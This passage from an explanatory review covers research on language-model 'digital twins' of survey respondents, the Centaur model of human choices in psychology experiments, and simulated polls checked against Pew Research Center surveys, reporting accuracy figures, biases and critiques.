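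The researchers also asked the model for the probability of each possible answer for 200 participants. They scored these probabilities on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving everyone the sample's overall percentages. The demographic twins scored 0.03, so demographics added almost nothing to the overall percentages. The twins with both interview and survey answers scored 0.28.

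The public 2022 General Social Survey matched the overall spread of participants' answers more closely than any set of twins did, but the twins were better at predicting which participant gave which answer.

Several of the researchers have a financial interest in the technology. Park and two co-authors founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, and two others have stakes in Simile or a similar company. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the companies. They preregistered the main measures and the interview comparison, but not the fine-tuned model or the twins that used survey answers.

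### Personality and choices with real money

The personality questionnaire measures five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. To make the test harder, Park and colleagues removed all of a person's answers about a trait before having the model predict it.

The correlation between each person's five trait scores and the twin's predictions averaged 0.73 with demographics and 0.86 with both interview and survey answers, compared with 0.95 for the person's own retest. These correlations are across one person's traits, so they can be high even if the twin predicts poorly how people differ.

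The size of the errors better shows what the personal data added. On a scale from 1 to 5, the demographic twins were off by an average of 0.65 points, no better than predicting the sample's average for everyone. The interview and survey answers reduced the error to 0.47, and people's own retests differed by 0.30. When the researchers compared people with one another on each trait, the interview twins' predictions correlated at 0.56 with the real scores, compared with 0.86 for the retest. The twins could therefore predict personality fairly well, but less well than the figure of 0.86 suggests.

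Participants also played economic games, and could earn up to $10 in bonuses each time they played. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. In the trust game, one player sends money, the researchers triple it, and the other player decides how much to send back. Another game involves contributing to a shared fund. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can cooperate or try to gain at the other's expense.

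| Method | Average error (0 to 1 scale) | Between-person correlation within a game |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with demographics | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Twin with the interview and survey answers | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| The person's own choices two weeks later | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28, so two hours of interviews and a long survey did not help the twins predict how much a person would give. The personal data helped them slightly to predict who would give more than others, but the correlation was very low. The fine-tuned model reduced the error to 0.24 only by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone.

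Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people value but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. The twins also behaved much like the underlying language model. With no personal information, Claude sent half of its money in the trust game and put half into the shared fund. The twins with interviews and surveys sent 52% and contributed 56%, whereas people sent 68% and contributed 74%. Personal data had a large effect only in the prisoner's dilemma, where the demographic twins cooperated 98% of the time, the twins with interviews and surveys 70%, and people 64%.

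### Twin-2K-500 and the 19 new studies

The Columbia project began with the public dataset that Ahn and colleagues later used. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a survey in which 2,058 American adults answered 500 questions over four rounds, taking an average of 2.42 hours. More than half the questions came from personality tests. Others tested reasoning and financial knowledge, measured attitudes to risk, repeated well-known psychology experiments, or asked whether the person would buy a product at a given price.

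The first twins built from these answers had a normalised accuracy of 88%, similar to the Stanford figure. But as Peng and colleagues point out, nobody had compared them with twins that used only demographics. Both projects had also relied on well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data.

Peng and colleagues therefore invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies between April and June 2025, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The studies covered subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and sharing misinformation. Before starting, the team registered 164 outcomes it would measure. It then gave the same questions to each person's twin, which was GPT-4.1 with all of that person's earlier answers in the prompt.

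| Information about the person | Accuracy | Between-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a scale from 1 to 7, an accuracy of 0.748 means the twins missed by about 1.5 points on average. With no personal information, the model missed by about 1.6. The difference between using the full data and using only demographics was even smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

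The personal data looks more useful when measured by correlation, which rose from 0.145 with demographics to a still low 0.197 with all the earlier answers. The model with no personal information had a correlation above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and its answers varied with the version.

Twins can get better at ranking people without getting much closer to their answers. On a question about how little control people feel they have, full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

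The twins ranked people more accurately on questions about personality, social conflict and technology than on questions about politics. They also did worse when one answer sounded more respectable, because they tended to give that answer.

The researchers also tried other ways of building the twins. Making GPT-4.1's answers less random raised the correlation to 0.232, the best result they found. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, a DeepSeek model and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the dataset did no better overall, and neither did Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments.

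The earlier answers may have contained little information about the new questions. To check this, the team trained a conventional decision-tree method on other participants' answers to each new question. Even with 650 people in the training data, its average correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as this method did when trained on about 180 people, which is respectable given that the twins were given no answers to the new questions.

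### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which their twins misrepresented people. Park and colleagues later ran similar tests on their own twins.

| Distortion | Peng and colleagues: twins with all earlier answers | Park and colleagues: twins with interviews and surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | Closer to a model with no personal data than to the real person | Closer to the real person |
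| Stereotyping | Closer to a demographic twin than to the real person | Slightly closer to the real person |
| Representation bias | More accurate for people with more education and income, and for political and religious moderates | Smaller gaps by education, income and politics than with demographics alone |
| Ideological biases | More favourable to both people and technology than the participants were | No clear party-political lean, but more trusting of other people than participants were |
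| Hyper-rationality | Too knowledgeable and too logical | No improvement in economic games |

Insufficient individuation means the twins are too similar to the underlying model and to one another. In the Columbia study, their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.175 from those of the model with no personal data and by 0.252 from those of the real people.

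This comparison is slightly biased against the twins, because two sets of answers from the same model share its tendencies, while people's answers include changes of mind that nobody could predict. Park and colleagues' twins with both kinds of data still passed the test, matching the real person's answer 73% of the time and the answer of a model with no personal data 64% of the time. The demographic twins failed, matching the person 61% of the time and the model 75% of the time.

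Stereotyping means that a twin answers as a typical member of the person's demographic group would. The Columbia twins differed from demographic twins by only 0.132, about half as much as they differed from the real people. Park and colleagues' twins matched the real person on 73% of answers and a demographic twin on 69%, but those with only an interview or only survey answers still leaned slightly towards the demographic answer. Opinions also followed politics more closely in all of these twins than in people. The average strength of the correlation between an opinion and political ideology was 0.26 in people, 0.57 in the demographic twins and 0.38 in the twins with both interview and survey data.

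Representation bias means that the twins predict some groups' answers better than others'. Peng and colleagues suggest that better-educated and richer people may appear more often in a model's training data, but these people may also answer more consistently. In the Stanford data, people without a high-school diploma and those with a household income under $10,000 were the hardest to predict, and they also changed their own answers the most after two weeks. The accuracy gap between education groups was 2.7 percentage points for predictions based on both interview and survey answers, and 6.9 for predictions based on demographics. When people retook the survey themselves, the gap in how well they matched their earlier answers was 3.5 points. The Columbia accuracy scores don't adjust for differences in consistency, so some of the bias they show may not come from the model.

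The Columbia twins answered more often than real people that others are fair and can be trusted. Their answers also showed more acceptance of hiring algorithms and less concern about targeted advertising. The twins' ideological biases were therefore not mainly about left and right. A company that used such twins to test a hiring algorithm would probably underestimate how many people object to it.

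The twins were most clearly hyper-rational on questions with a right answer, such as those about marketplace fees, where they tended to get everything right. They also did not show some common human biases, such as the default effect, which is people's tendency to stick with an option already selected for them. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because they had learned the classic result from published research. A test that used only famous experiments would therefore have made them look more human than they were.

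In the Stanford study, hyper-rationality was the only one of eight statistical distortions that richer personal data did not reduce. The measure counts only simulated choices that are closer than people's to the choice that earns the player the most money. If errors in both directions count, the interview and survey answers closed 42% of the gap between demographic twins and people, almost all of it in the prisoner's dilemma.

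Twins also exaggerate experimental effects. Park and colleagues' demographic twins overestimated the effects in the five psychology experiments by a median factor of 8.2, and the twins with both kinds of data by 4.9. A researcher who used twins to choose a study's sample size would therefore recruit too few people. For the four experiments that had a clear effect in people, the interview twins' results implied that 3 to 20 participants per group would be enough, when 21 to 145 would be needed.

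### Why the two projects read so differently

Part of the difference comes from the measures. The 85% figure is accuracy divided by participants' own consistency on the retest, while the 0.748 has no such adjustment. The Stanford survey scores count only exact matches, but the Columbia scores include credit for near misses, which narrows the gap between poor and good predictions. The high correlations in the first Stanford report were also calculated across questions, not across people.

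Using the same kind of correlation narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. On survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues' best twins had a between-person correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.76 for the retest. Park and colleagues estimated the correlation between the attitudes underlying the answers, which usually gives a higher figure than an ordinary correlation, but probably not three times higher.

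The choice of language model explains little. When Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, accuracy on the social survey rose by about four percentage points for every kind of twin, including the demographic ones, so the advantage of full personal data over demographics grew by only 0.2 points. Newer models did not improve the Columbia team's results overall.

The difference seems to depend more on how closely the personal data relates to the question than on whether the data comes from interviews or questionnaires. The Stanford twins did equally well with either one. The General Social Survey asks about abortion in seven different circumstances, and the researchers removed at most four questions from the prompt at a time, so the survey twins always had some of the person's other answers about abortion. This is a fair test of filling in a missing answer, but that is easier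 than predicting a reaction to something new. The Columbia twins had to predict opinions about hiring algorithms from personality tests, logic puzzles and shopping choices.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from within the Stanford study, where the people, the model and the personal data stayed the same. The twins that did well on the social survey had a between-person correlation of only 0.11 in the economic games, lower than the Columbia average. People talk about their politics and religion in a life-story interview but rarely mention roads. Within the survey, the 2024 interview twins had correlations of 0.84 for political views and 0.75 for religious attendance, but 0.20 for confidence in banks and 0.14 for spending on roads.

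A German study supports the same explanation. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey not designed for building twins. They used three open models and had the twins answer 183 held-out questions. The best between-person correlation was 0.590, about three times the Columbia average, and the best accuracy was 78.8%, with credit for near misses. They had no interviews and used smaller models than the Stanford team, but the questions came from the same survey as the personal data. Answers on some of the panel's topics, such as work and family, are probably also easier to predict than reactions to a new product or article.

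A researcher who wants to fill in missing survey answers can therefore expect results like Stanford's, while one who wants to predict how particular people will react to something unlike anything they have discussed should expect results closer to Columbia's.

### What improves a digital twin

Kinzinger and Hartmann used the same people and questions to compare several ways of building a twin. More information about a person improved both accuracy and correlation, but with diminishing returns. They ranked the earlier questions by how much people's answers varied, since a question that everyone answers the same way provides little information about any of them. The top three quarters of the questions provided most of the benefit. When the model reasoned before answering, it ranked people better but came no closer to their answers.

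Studies agree less about whether to give the model a person's original answers or a summary. Kinzinger and Hartmann got higher accuracy from the original answers with all three models when they used all the available questions. Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long did about as well, and Park and colleagues lost less than a percentage point by summarising their interviews.

Models can be slightly more accurate when given a well-organised summary of a person's survey answers instead of the original answers. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) summarised each person's Twin-2K-500 answers in three profiles, covering their background, decision-making and values. In a test on 100 people with two small OpenAI models, the profiles raised accuracy over the full set of answers by 1.27 percentage points with GPT-5.4 nano and 1.19 with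 GPT-5.4 mini.

Most of the gain came from the profile of what people value. Adding it to the other two raised accuracy by 1.44 points with nano and 1.22 with mini, whereas the profile of how people make decisions made no significant difference overall. Letting the model that wrote the profiles speculate more freely about the person did not help either. The gain was also mostly limited to questions about buying products, which made up a third of the scored answers. When Ye and colleagues gave all 17 tasks equal weight, the overall gain remained significant only with mini.

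The same three researchers got a larger gain by building profiles for one task. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026), an automated process searched for traits that help predict whether someone would buy a product at a given price. It proposed six traits and kept two, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, which it measured from seven of the person's earlier answers. It also produced a rule for when each trait should affect the prediction. For example, a taste for distinctive brands matters only if the product is clearly mainstream or clearly unusual.

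Deng and colleagues developed the profiles with 20 people and 20 products, then tested them on 30 other people and 20 other products. The participants had answered the same purchase questions in two rounds. With GPT-5.4 nano, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 62.3% against their first-round answers and from 55.8% to 62.6% against their second. When the models read the full survey history instead, three others, including the larger GPT-5.4, were not consistently more accurate than nano, so choosing the right seven answers helped more reliably than using a bigger model.

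People gave the same answer in both rounds 85% of the time, so the new profiles closed only about a fifth of the gap between the original twins and the retest. Deng and colleagues tested the profiles only on shopping questions. The process also needs real answers to learn from, which limits its use for a subject that nobody has surveyed.

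## Models trained to predict choices in experiments

A digital twin usually predicts each survey answer separately, using what the person has said about other things. In many psychology experiments, people make dozens or hundreds of choices in a row, and each may depend on how earlier ones turned out. In a two-armed bandit task, for example, a person repeatedly picks one of two slot machines without knowing which pays more.

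A model that predicts behaviour trial by trial receives the instructions and a record of everything that has happened so far, then predicts the person's next choice. Before predicting the following choice, it receives what the person actually chose and won. By the fiftieth trial, it has 49 examples of the same person doing the same task. A survey twin gets no such feedback on its predictions.

### Psych-101 and Centaur

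*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, the best-known model of this kind. The researchers first assembled Psych-101, a dataset of about 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 experiments on gambling, memory, learning, planning and other subjects. They transcribed the experiments into plain text, so a bandit session becomes a long series of sentences such as "You press J and get 30 points."

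They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts. They left its original parameters fixed and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total. The training counted only errors in predicting people's choices, so Centaur was not trained to predict the text of the instructions.

The researchers compared Centaur with the original Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models from psychology. A cognitive model is a set of equations describing how people might learn or decide. One of the simplest, the Rescorla-Wagner model, updates its estimate of what a slot machine is worth after every result:

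new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

With an old value of 0.5, a payout of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the machine's new value is 0.75. The model then predicts that the person will probably choose the machine with the higher value.

### Scoring the probability of each choice

Binz and colleagues scored the models by the probability they gave to what people actually did:

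negative log-likelihood = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the person's first choice, p₂ to the second, and so on. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to a person's three choices between two machines. The three terms are 0.22, 0.51 and 1.20, which average 0.65. Always giving each machine a probability of 0.5 would score ln 2, or 0.69, so this model is only slightly better than guessing, although it favoured the machine the person chose two times out of three. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, because giving the person's choice a probability of 0.01 adds a term of 4.6.

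The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that were not in the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Task with a changed structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
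| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur's score of 0.44 means it typically gave the choices new participants made a probability of about 64% (e^−0.44), compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments compared.

The new story replaced spaceships searching for treasure with magic carpets, in a game whose rules Centaur had seen during training. The changed structure added a third option to a two-option bandit task. Psych-101 had no bandits with exactly three options, though it had some with more. The logic questions came from an American law school admission test that normally offers five answers per question. Guessing randomly among five answers would score 1.61, so if the experiment kept that format, Centaur did better than Llama but no better than chance.

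The cognitive models were also at a disadvantage. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that Binz and colleagues gave each model a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists typically fit the parameters to each individual. A model with one learning rate for everyone cannot adjust to a slow learner, while Centaur can infer from earlier trials that someone is slow to change. In the three-option task, the cognitive model used parameters from a two-option task and scored little better than guessing, which would score 1.10. Centaur's large lead there is therefore due as much to the weak baseline as to Centaur's own performance.

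### What earlier choices contribute

Earlier choices show which option a person currently prefers. They also show habits, such as repeating a key or alternating between keys, which a model could use without knowing what the task is.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models came from patterns in people's earlier choices. Centaur beat the cognitive models in some experiments even without a description of the task, but in others it did worse than they did when the researchers removed the earlier choices.

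Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. When they deleted the instructions but kept the record of each trial, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the choices, Centaur beat the cognitive models on two. When they replaced the instructions with an order to always choose J, Centaur continued to predict what people had done and again beat the cognitive models on all four.

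Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns and does not truly understand instructions. The test with the instruction to choose J is weak evidence for this, because the rest of the transcript showed a participant who kept choosing other keys. Someone predicting that participant's choices would reasonably expect the disobedience to continue. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of the information that the alterations removed.

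A larger re-analysis gives less support to the idea of a shortcut. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and tested eight of them on altered versions of 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

share kept = (guessing score − altered score) ÷ (guessing score − original score)

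With two options, an original score of 0.44 and an altered score of 0.48, the share kept is (0.69 − 0.48) ÷ (0.69 − 0.44), or 0.84.

| What the model could read | Average share kept |
|---|---|
| The full text | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Choices, with vague words such as "some points" in place of what people saw and won | −0.12 |
| Choices only, with a list of the possible responses | −0.26 |

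The instructions mattered little, as Liu and Ding had found, but the models did badly without the details of what people saw and won. Choices alone were enough in the two sequential tasks Xie and Zhu had examined, but not in the average experiment.

A model that lacked information could still score zero by giving every option the same probability. These models scored below zero by being confident and wrong, probably in part because they had never seen such vague text in training. A model trained on choices alone might do better, so the experiment shows what information these models used, but not how much the choices contained.

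Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, the order carries no information, and shuffling barely changed the predictions. Shuffling changed them much more in a task where people chose between money now and money later, and each offer depended on their previous answer. A model sensitive to the task should produce both results, but a model that ignored all the earlier trials would also pass the odd-one-out test.

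### When the model makes its own choices

A model can predict a person's choices well and still behave unlike a person when it generates choices itself. Suppose someone picks the left machine for 55 trials, notices that it has stopped paying, and picks the right one for the next 45. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a simulated player that follows the rule will never switch machines.

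Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play by itself, with its own earlier choices in the transcript instead of a person's. In one task, the better of the two machines it could choose became the worse one halfway through. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the old machine to the end. The original Llama was worse at prediction but switched more convincingly. The comparison data came from a simulated Rescorla-Wagner learner, so this test does not directly measure how much Centaur's behavior differed from people's.

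The second task did use human data. Players made either one or six free choices between two machines. People explore more when they have six, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur did not show this difference, and its choices did not improve over the six trials the way people's did.

This conflicts with the original study, in which Centaur averaged 54.1 points in the same kind of game, close to people's 52.8. A player can earn a human-like total without choosing in a human-like order, which may explain part of the conflict, but it can't easily explain all of it, since Binz and colleagues also reported a human-like level of exploration.

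Centaur did worst on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. Players must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards, such as sorting by colour, and notice when the rule changes. Centaur stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people did. A cognitive model designed for the test predicted people's choices better than Centaur and played more like them.

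Centaur also lacks some basic human limits. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment or when given absurd instructions. According to a news article in Science (2025), critics had seen the model recall more digits and respond faster than people can.

### Whether prediction explains behaviour

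*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition. The same training method could probably fit data that no human would produce, such as better memory for long lists than for short ones, which a theory of memory should rule out. The paper also notes that nobody has tested people on the text versions of the experiments that Centaur reads, so it is unclear whether people would behave the same way in them.

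A model may be able to predict human choices closely without being trained on them. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about the structure of the spaceship game without training them on it. Some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

Marcel Binz, who led the Centaur project, accepts part of the criticism. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". His team sees it more as a tool for finding one. In an example from the original study, people chose between two products using four experts' ratings. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the explanation that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted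 well and this strategy did not, and found that people had sided with a better expert against the majority. A revised model that weighed both the number of positive ratings and the quality of the experts fit the data as well as Centaur did and was also understandable to people.

### Later models and unfamiliar experiments

Researchers have since trained models on other kinds of behavioural data. Oh and Gobet list Be.FM, which draws on behavioural science literature, Socrates, which uses large social surveys, and HumanLLM, which uses social media. GeCCo uses a language model to write cognitive models as computer code, and these cognitive models matched or beat Centaur while remaining readable.

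Among the models Oh and Gobet trained, size mattered little for familiar experiments. One with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants in those experiments. But on 18 unfamiliar experiments, larger models did clearly better, and only three of the 14 trained models beat a 14-billion-parameter model that had never trained on Psych-101. Training on 160 experiments therefore did not give the smaller models a broad ability to predict behaviour in new ones.

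Some of what Centaur learned seems to transfer to new tasks. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested it on new tasks from Psych-201, a dataset covering about 208,000 people. Training on Psych-101 improved its predictions on these tasks by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This weakens the argument that Centaur learned only patterns specific to its training tasks, though the study does not directly address the critics' experiments.

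The same study found that training a language model to be an assistant usually makes it worse at predicting people. Most digital twins run on such assistants. The loss in predictive performance was small but appeared in every model family tested, and in the Qwen models it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Reasoning tasks were among the worst affected, perhaps because developers train assistants to give correct answers and people often don't.

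### One person or the average participant

A model trained on many people's choices can learn more than how the average person behaves. In the spaceship game, some players repeat whatever was rewarded last time, others plan using the rules, and others mix the two. When Centaur played by itself, its runs showed a similar range of strategies. But to predict whether a particular new player will plan ahead, Centaur has to infer it from that player's choices, and Psych-101 does not track individuals across experiments. The Columbia team gained nothing by using Centaur to build its digital twins, which had to carry information from one topic to another.

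Giving a model background facts about a person doesn't improve its predictions much either. In the Psych-201 study, Binz and colleagues added facts such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results before each transcript. The effect on individual predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, and it was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. The models could also see the person's earlier choices, which may have made the facts redundant after a few trials. It is therefore unclear from this result whether such facts would help predict someone's first choice.

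*Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a model can learn about a person in one task and use that information in another. The researchers recruited 601 Americans, most of whom completed six tasks each. They first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on Psych-101, then trained it to predict a person's choices in one task from a record of the same person's behaviour in another. To check whether the model used information about the individual, they also gave it a different person's record or no record. The table shows the model's negative log-likelihood for people who were not in the training data.

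| Kind of task predicted | No record | Another person's record | The person's own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning which option pays | 0.810 | 0.798 | 0.774 |
| Choices about risk and delay | 0.889 | 0.858 | 0.790 |
| Categories and estimates | 0.804 | 0.786 | 0.780 |
| Sharing and cooperation | 1.125 | 1.119 | 1.065 |

The person's own record gave the best predictions in every category, so the model learned something about individuals. For risk and delay, using the person's own record instead of someone else's raised the typical probability of the actual choice by about 7%. For categories and estimates, the gain was less than 1%. These figures probably understate the record's predictive value, because the model also had the person's earlier choices in the task it was predicting.

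The ability carried over less well to tasks left out of the cross-task training. When Asano and colleagues held out each of the 12 tasks in turn, the new model beat the version trained only on Psych-101 on nine of them, usually by less than 0.01. The new model's predictions also understated how much people differed in the number of points they missed out on in a two-armed bandit task.

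## Simulated respondents checked against national polls

A pollster who wants to know what share of the public supports a new tax doesn't need to know what any particular respondent thinks of it. Digital twins that predict individuals poorly could therefore still produce accurate poll results. To test this, researchers add up the twins' answers and compare the totals with those from real people.

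### How individual errors cancel

Suppose ten people answer a yes-or-no question and five of them say yes. Two models predict their answers.

| | "Yes" predicted as "no" | "No" predicted as "yes" | People predicted correctly | Predicted share of "yes" | Error in the poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 people | 2 people | 60% | 50% | 0 points |
| Model B | 0 people | 2 people | 80% | 70% | 20 points |

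Model A is wrong about four people, but its mistakes go both ways and cancel, so its poll is perfect. Model B is wrong about only two, but both mistakes add a "yes", so its poll is 20 points off. If a is the share of people whose "yes" the model predicted as "no", and b is the share whose "no" it predicted as "yes", then:

share of people predicted wrongly = a + b

error in the poll = |b − a|

A simulated poll's error, in percentage points, cannot be larger than the percentage of individual predictions that are wrong. If the poll is 12 points off, at least 12% of the individual predictions must be wrong, but many may be wrong even when the poll result is exactly right.

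Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, reports in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that it simulated a sample whose overall approval of President Trump was close to the true figure. But the model had turned about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump into approvers, so it must also have turned many approvers into disapprovers. According to *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Verasight's first simulated samples came within four points on common political questions, but the errors for subgroups averaged ten points and reached 30 for the smallest.

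Adding more simulated people reduces only the errors that are as likely to be too high as too low. If each twin's guess on a scale from 0 to 100 is typically off by 20 points in a random direction, the average of 2,500 twins is typically off by 20 ÷ √2,500, or 0.4 points. If every twin also guesses five points too high, the average stays about five points too high however many twins there are.

### Early simulated samples

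Lisa Argyle and colleagues published one of the first large tests in 2023. They gave a language model written descriptions of thousands of people from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and had it predict how each person had voted. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that the predictions matched people's actual votes 90% of the time. Most Americans' votes are easy to guess from their party, which makes the 90% figure less impressive. Argyle's test also covered votes going back to 2012, so the model could have read about some of the election results.

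Later work found problems that a single accuracy figure would not show. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues studied whose opinions language models reflect and found, according to Verasight's summary, that simulating respondents works much better for majority groups, especially white people. In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers varied far less than real ones, and that the same prompt gave different results over three months.

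### Pew's twins of its own panelists

In September 2026, the American polling organisation Pew Research Center published a much more detailed comparison, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* The researchers built digital twins of people on Pew's survey panel and asked the twins nearly 300 questions from three surveys that the same people had just answered.

Each twin's prompt listed facts such as the person's age, income, religious attendance and past votes. It also included 71 items from a political survey the person had taken in 2025, on topics from trust in other people to transgender athletes. GPT-5.1, acting as a social scientist, then added observations about the person, much as GPT-4o had done for Park and colleagues' first twins. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason only briefly, answered the survey one question at a time and could see its earlier answers. Each twin got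 the questions in the same order as its human counterpart, and in Spanish if that person had taken the survey in Spanish.

The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between the share of twins and the share of people who gave an answer.

| Survey in 2026 | People with a twin | Everyone | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6,700 | 11.3 | 15.1 | 12.2 |
| March | 3,398 | 14.7 | 16.6 | 16.7 |
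| April | 4,981 | 11.2 | 16.4 | 11.9 |
| Average | – | 12.4 | 16.1 | 13.6 |

The party columns include people who only lean towards a party. The average error was 12.5 points for white adults and 15.1 for Black adults. On about 28% of the questions, the average error was more than 15 points.

Most of the 12 points of error must come from mistakes that many twins shared. Each twin simulated someone who had taken the survey, so the errors did not come from polling the wrong people. With thousands of twins, random mistakes in both directions would have mostly cancelled out.

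Pew Research Center notes that asking a model directly for the percentage of Americans who hold a view usually gives better estimates than simulating individuals with twins. The study used twins to see which groups and questions the model got wrong.

### Questions about recent events

A model may do well on an old survey question because its training data included the results. The data can't include unpublished results, and if the question concerns a new event, it may not cover the event either. The table shows some percentages from Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) and the main report.

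| Opinion or experience | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's performance (January) | 37 | 46 |
| Approve of Trump's performance (April) | 34 | 46 |
| Find it acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces | 38 | 17 |
| Approve of the military strikes on Iran | 36 | 48 |
| Have heard a lot about data centers | 25 | 3 |

The simulated approval rating stayed at 46% while the real one fell. Repeating the 40% from the organisation's last poll of 2025 would have been more accurate, with an error of three points in January and six in April. The twins of Democrats were nearly right, but 88% of the Republican twins approved of Trump in April, compared with 69% of real Republicans.

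The model may have failed here because it lacked recent news, not because it knew little about people. Someone who had spent the past year at sea might understand Republican voters well and still not know that some had turned against the president. Researchers could test this explanation by adding a news summary to the prompt and rerunning the survey.

Missing news is a weaker explanation for the data center result. If the model hadn't known that data centers were in the news, it should have overestimated how many people had heard nothing about them. Instead, only 3% of twins had heard nothing, compared with 26% of people, and 94% gave the middle answer, "a little", compared with 49% of people.

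The surveys also included more than 120 questions that Pew Research Center had asked before, some for many years. The average error on these questions was 12 points, the same as for the surveys as a whole, and did not depend on how much opinion had changed over time. A lack of recent news therefore can't be the main reason for the errors.

The researchers also ran the January survey with GPT-5.1 in place of Claude Opus 4.6, using the same 6,700 people. Its average error was about 13 points, compared with about 11 for Opus. But according to Pew Research Center, GPT-5.1 came within five points on Trump's approval rating and on face coverings, and Opus did not. GPT-5.1 is the older model, so it is unlikely to have had more recent news.

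GPT-5.1 also made large errors. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026), 100% of the GPT-5.1 twins were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 69% of people and 70% of the Opus twins. Among Republicans, 74% of real people and 85% of the Opus twins viewed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, favourably, while 63% of the GPT-5.1 twins viewed him unfavourably. GPT-5.1 tended to choose answers at the ends of a scale, and Opus those in the middle.

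### Exaggerated agreement within groups

Opinions that were common within a group were often nearly universal among its twins. Among Hispanic adults, 97% of twins said they were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup, compared with 43% of people. Among Republicans, 95% of twins expressed a favourable view of Israel, compared with 58% of people. Among Democrats, 86% of twins said billionaires were bad for the country, compared with 45% of people.

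This can also exaggerate the differences between groups. When asked whether the conflict with Iran would make the Iranian people worse off, 56% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans said yes, a gap of 39 points. Among the twins, the gap was 81 points. But on face coverings, the gap between the parties was smaller among the twins than among real people, at 34 points compared with 56.

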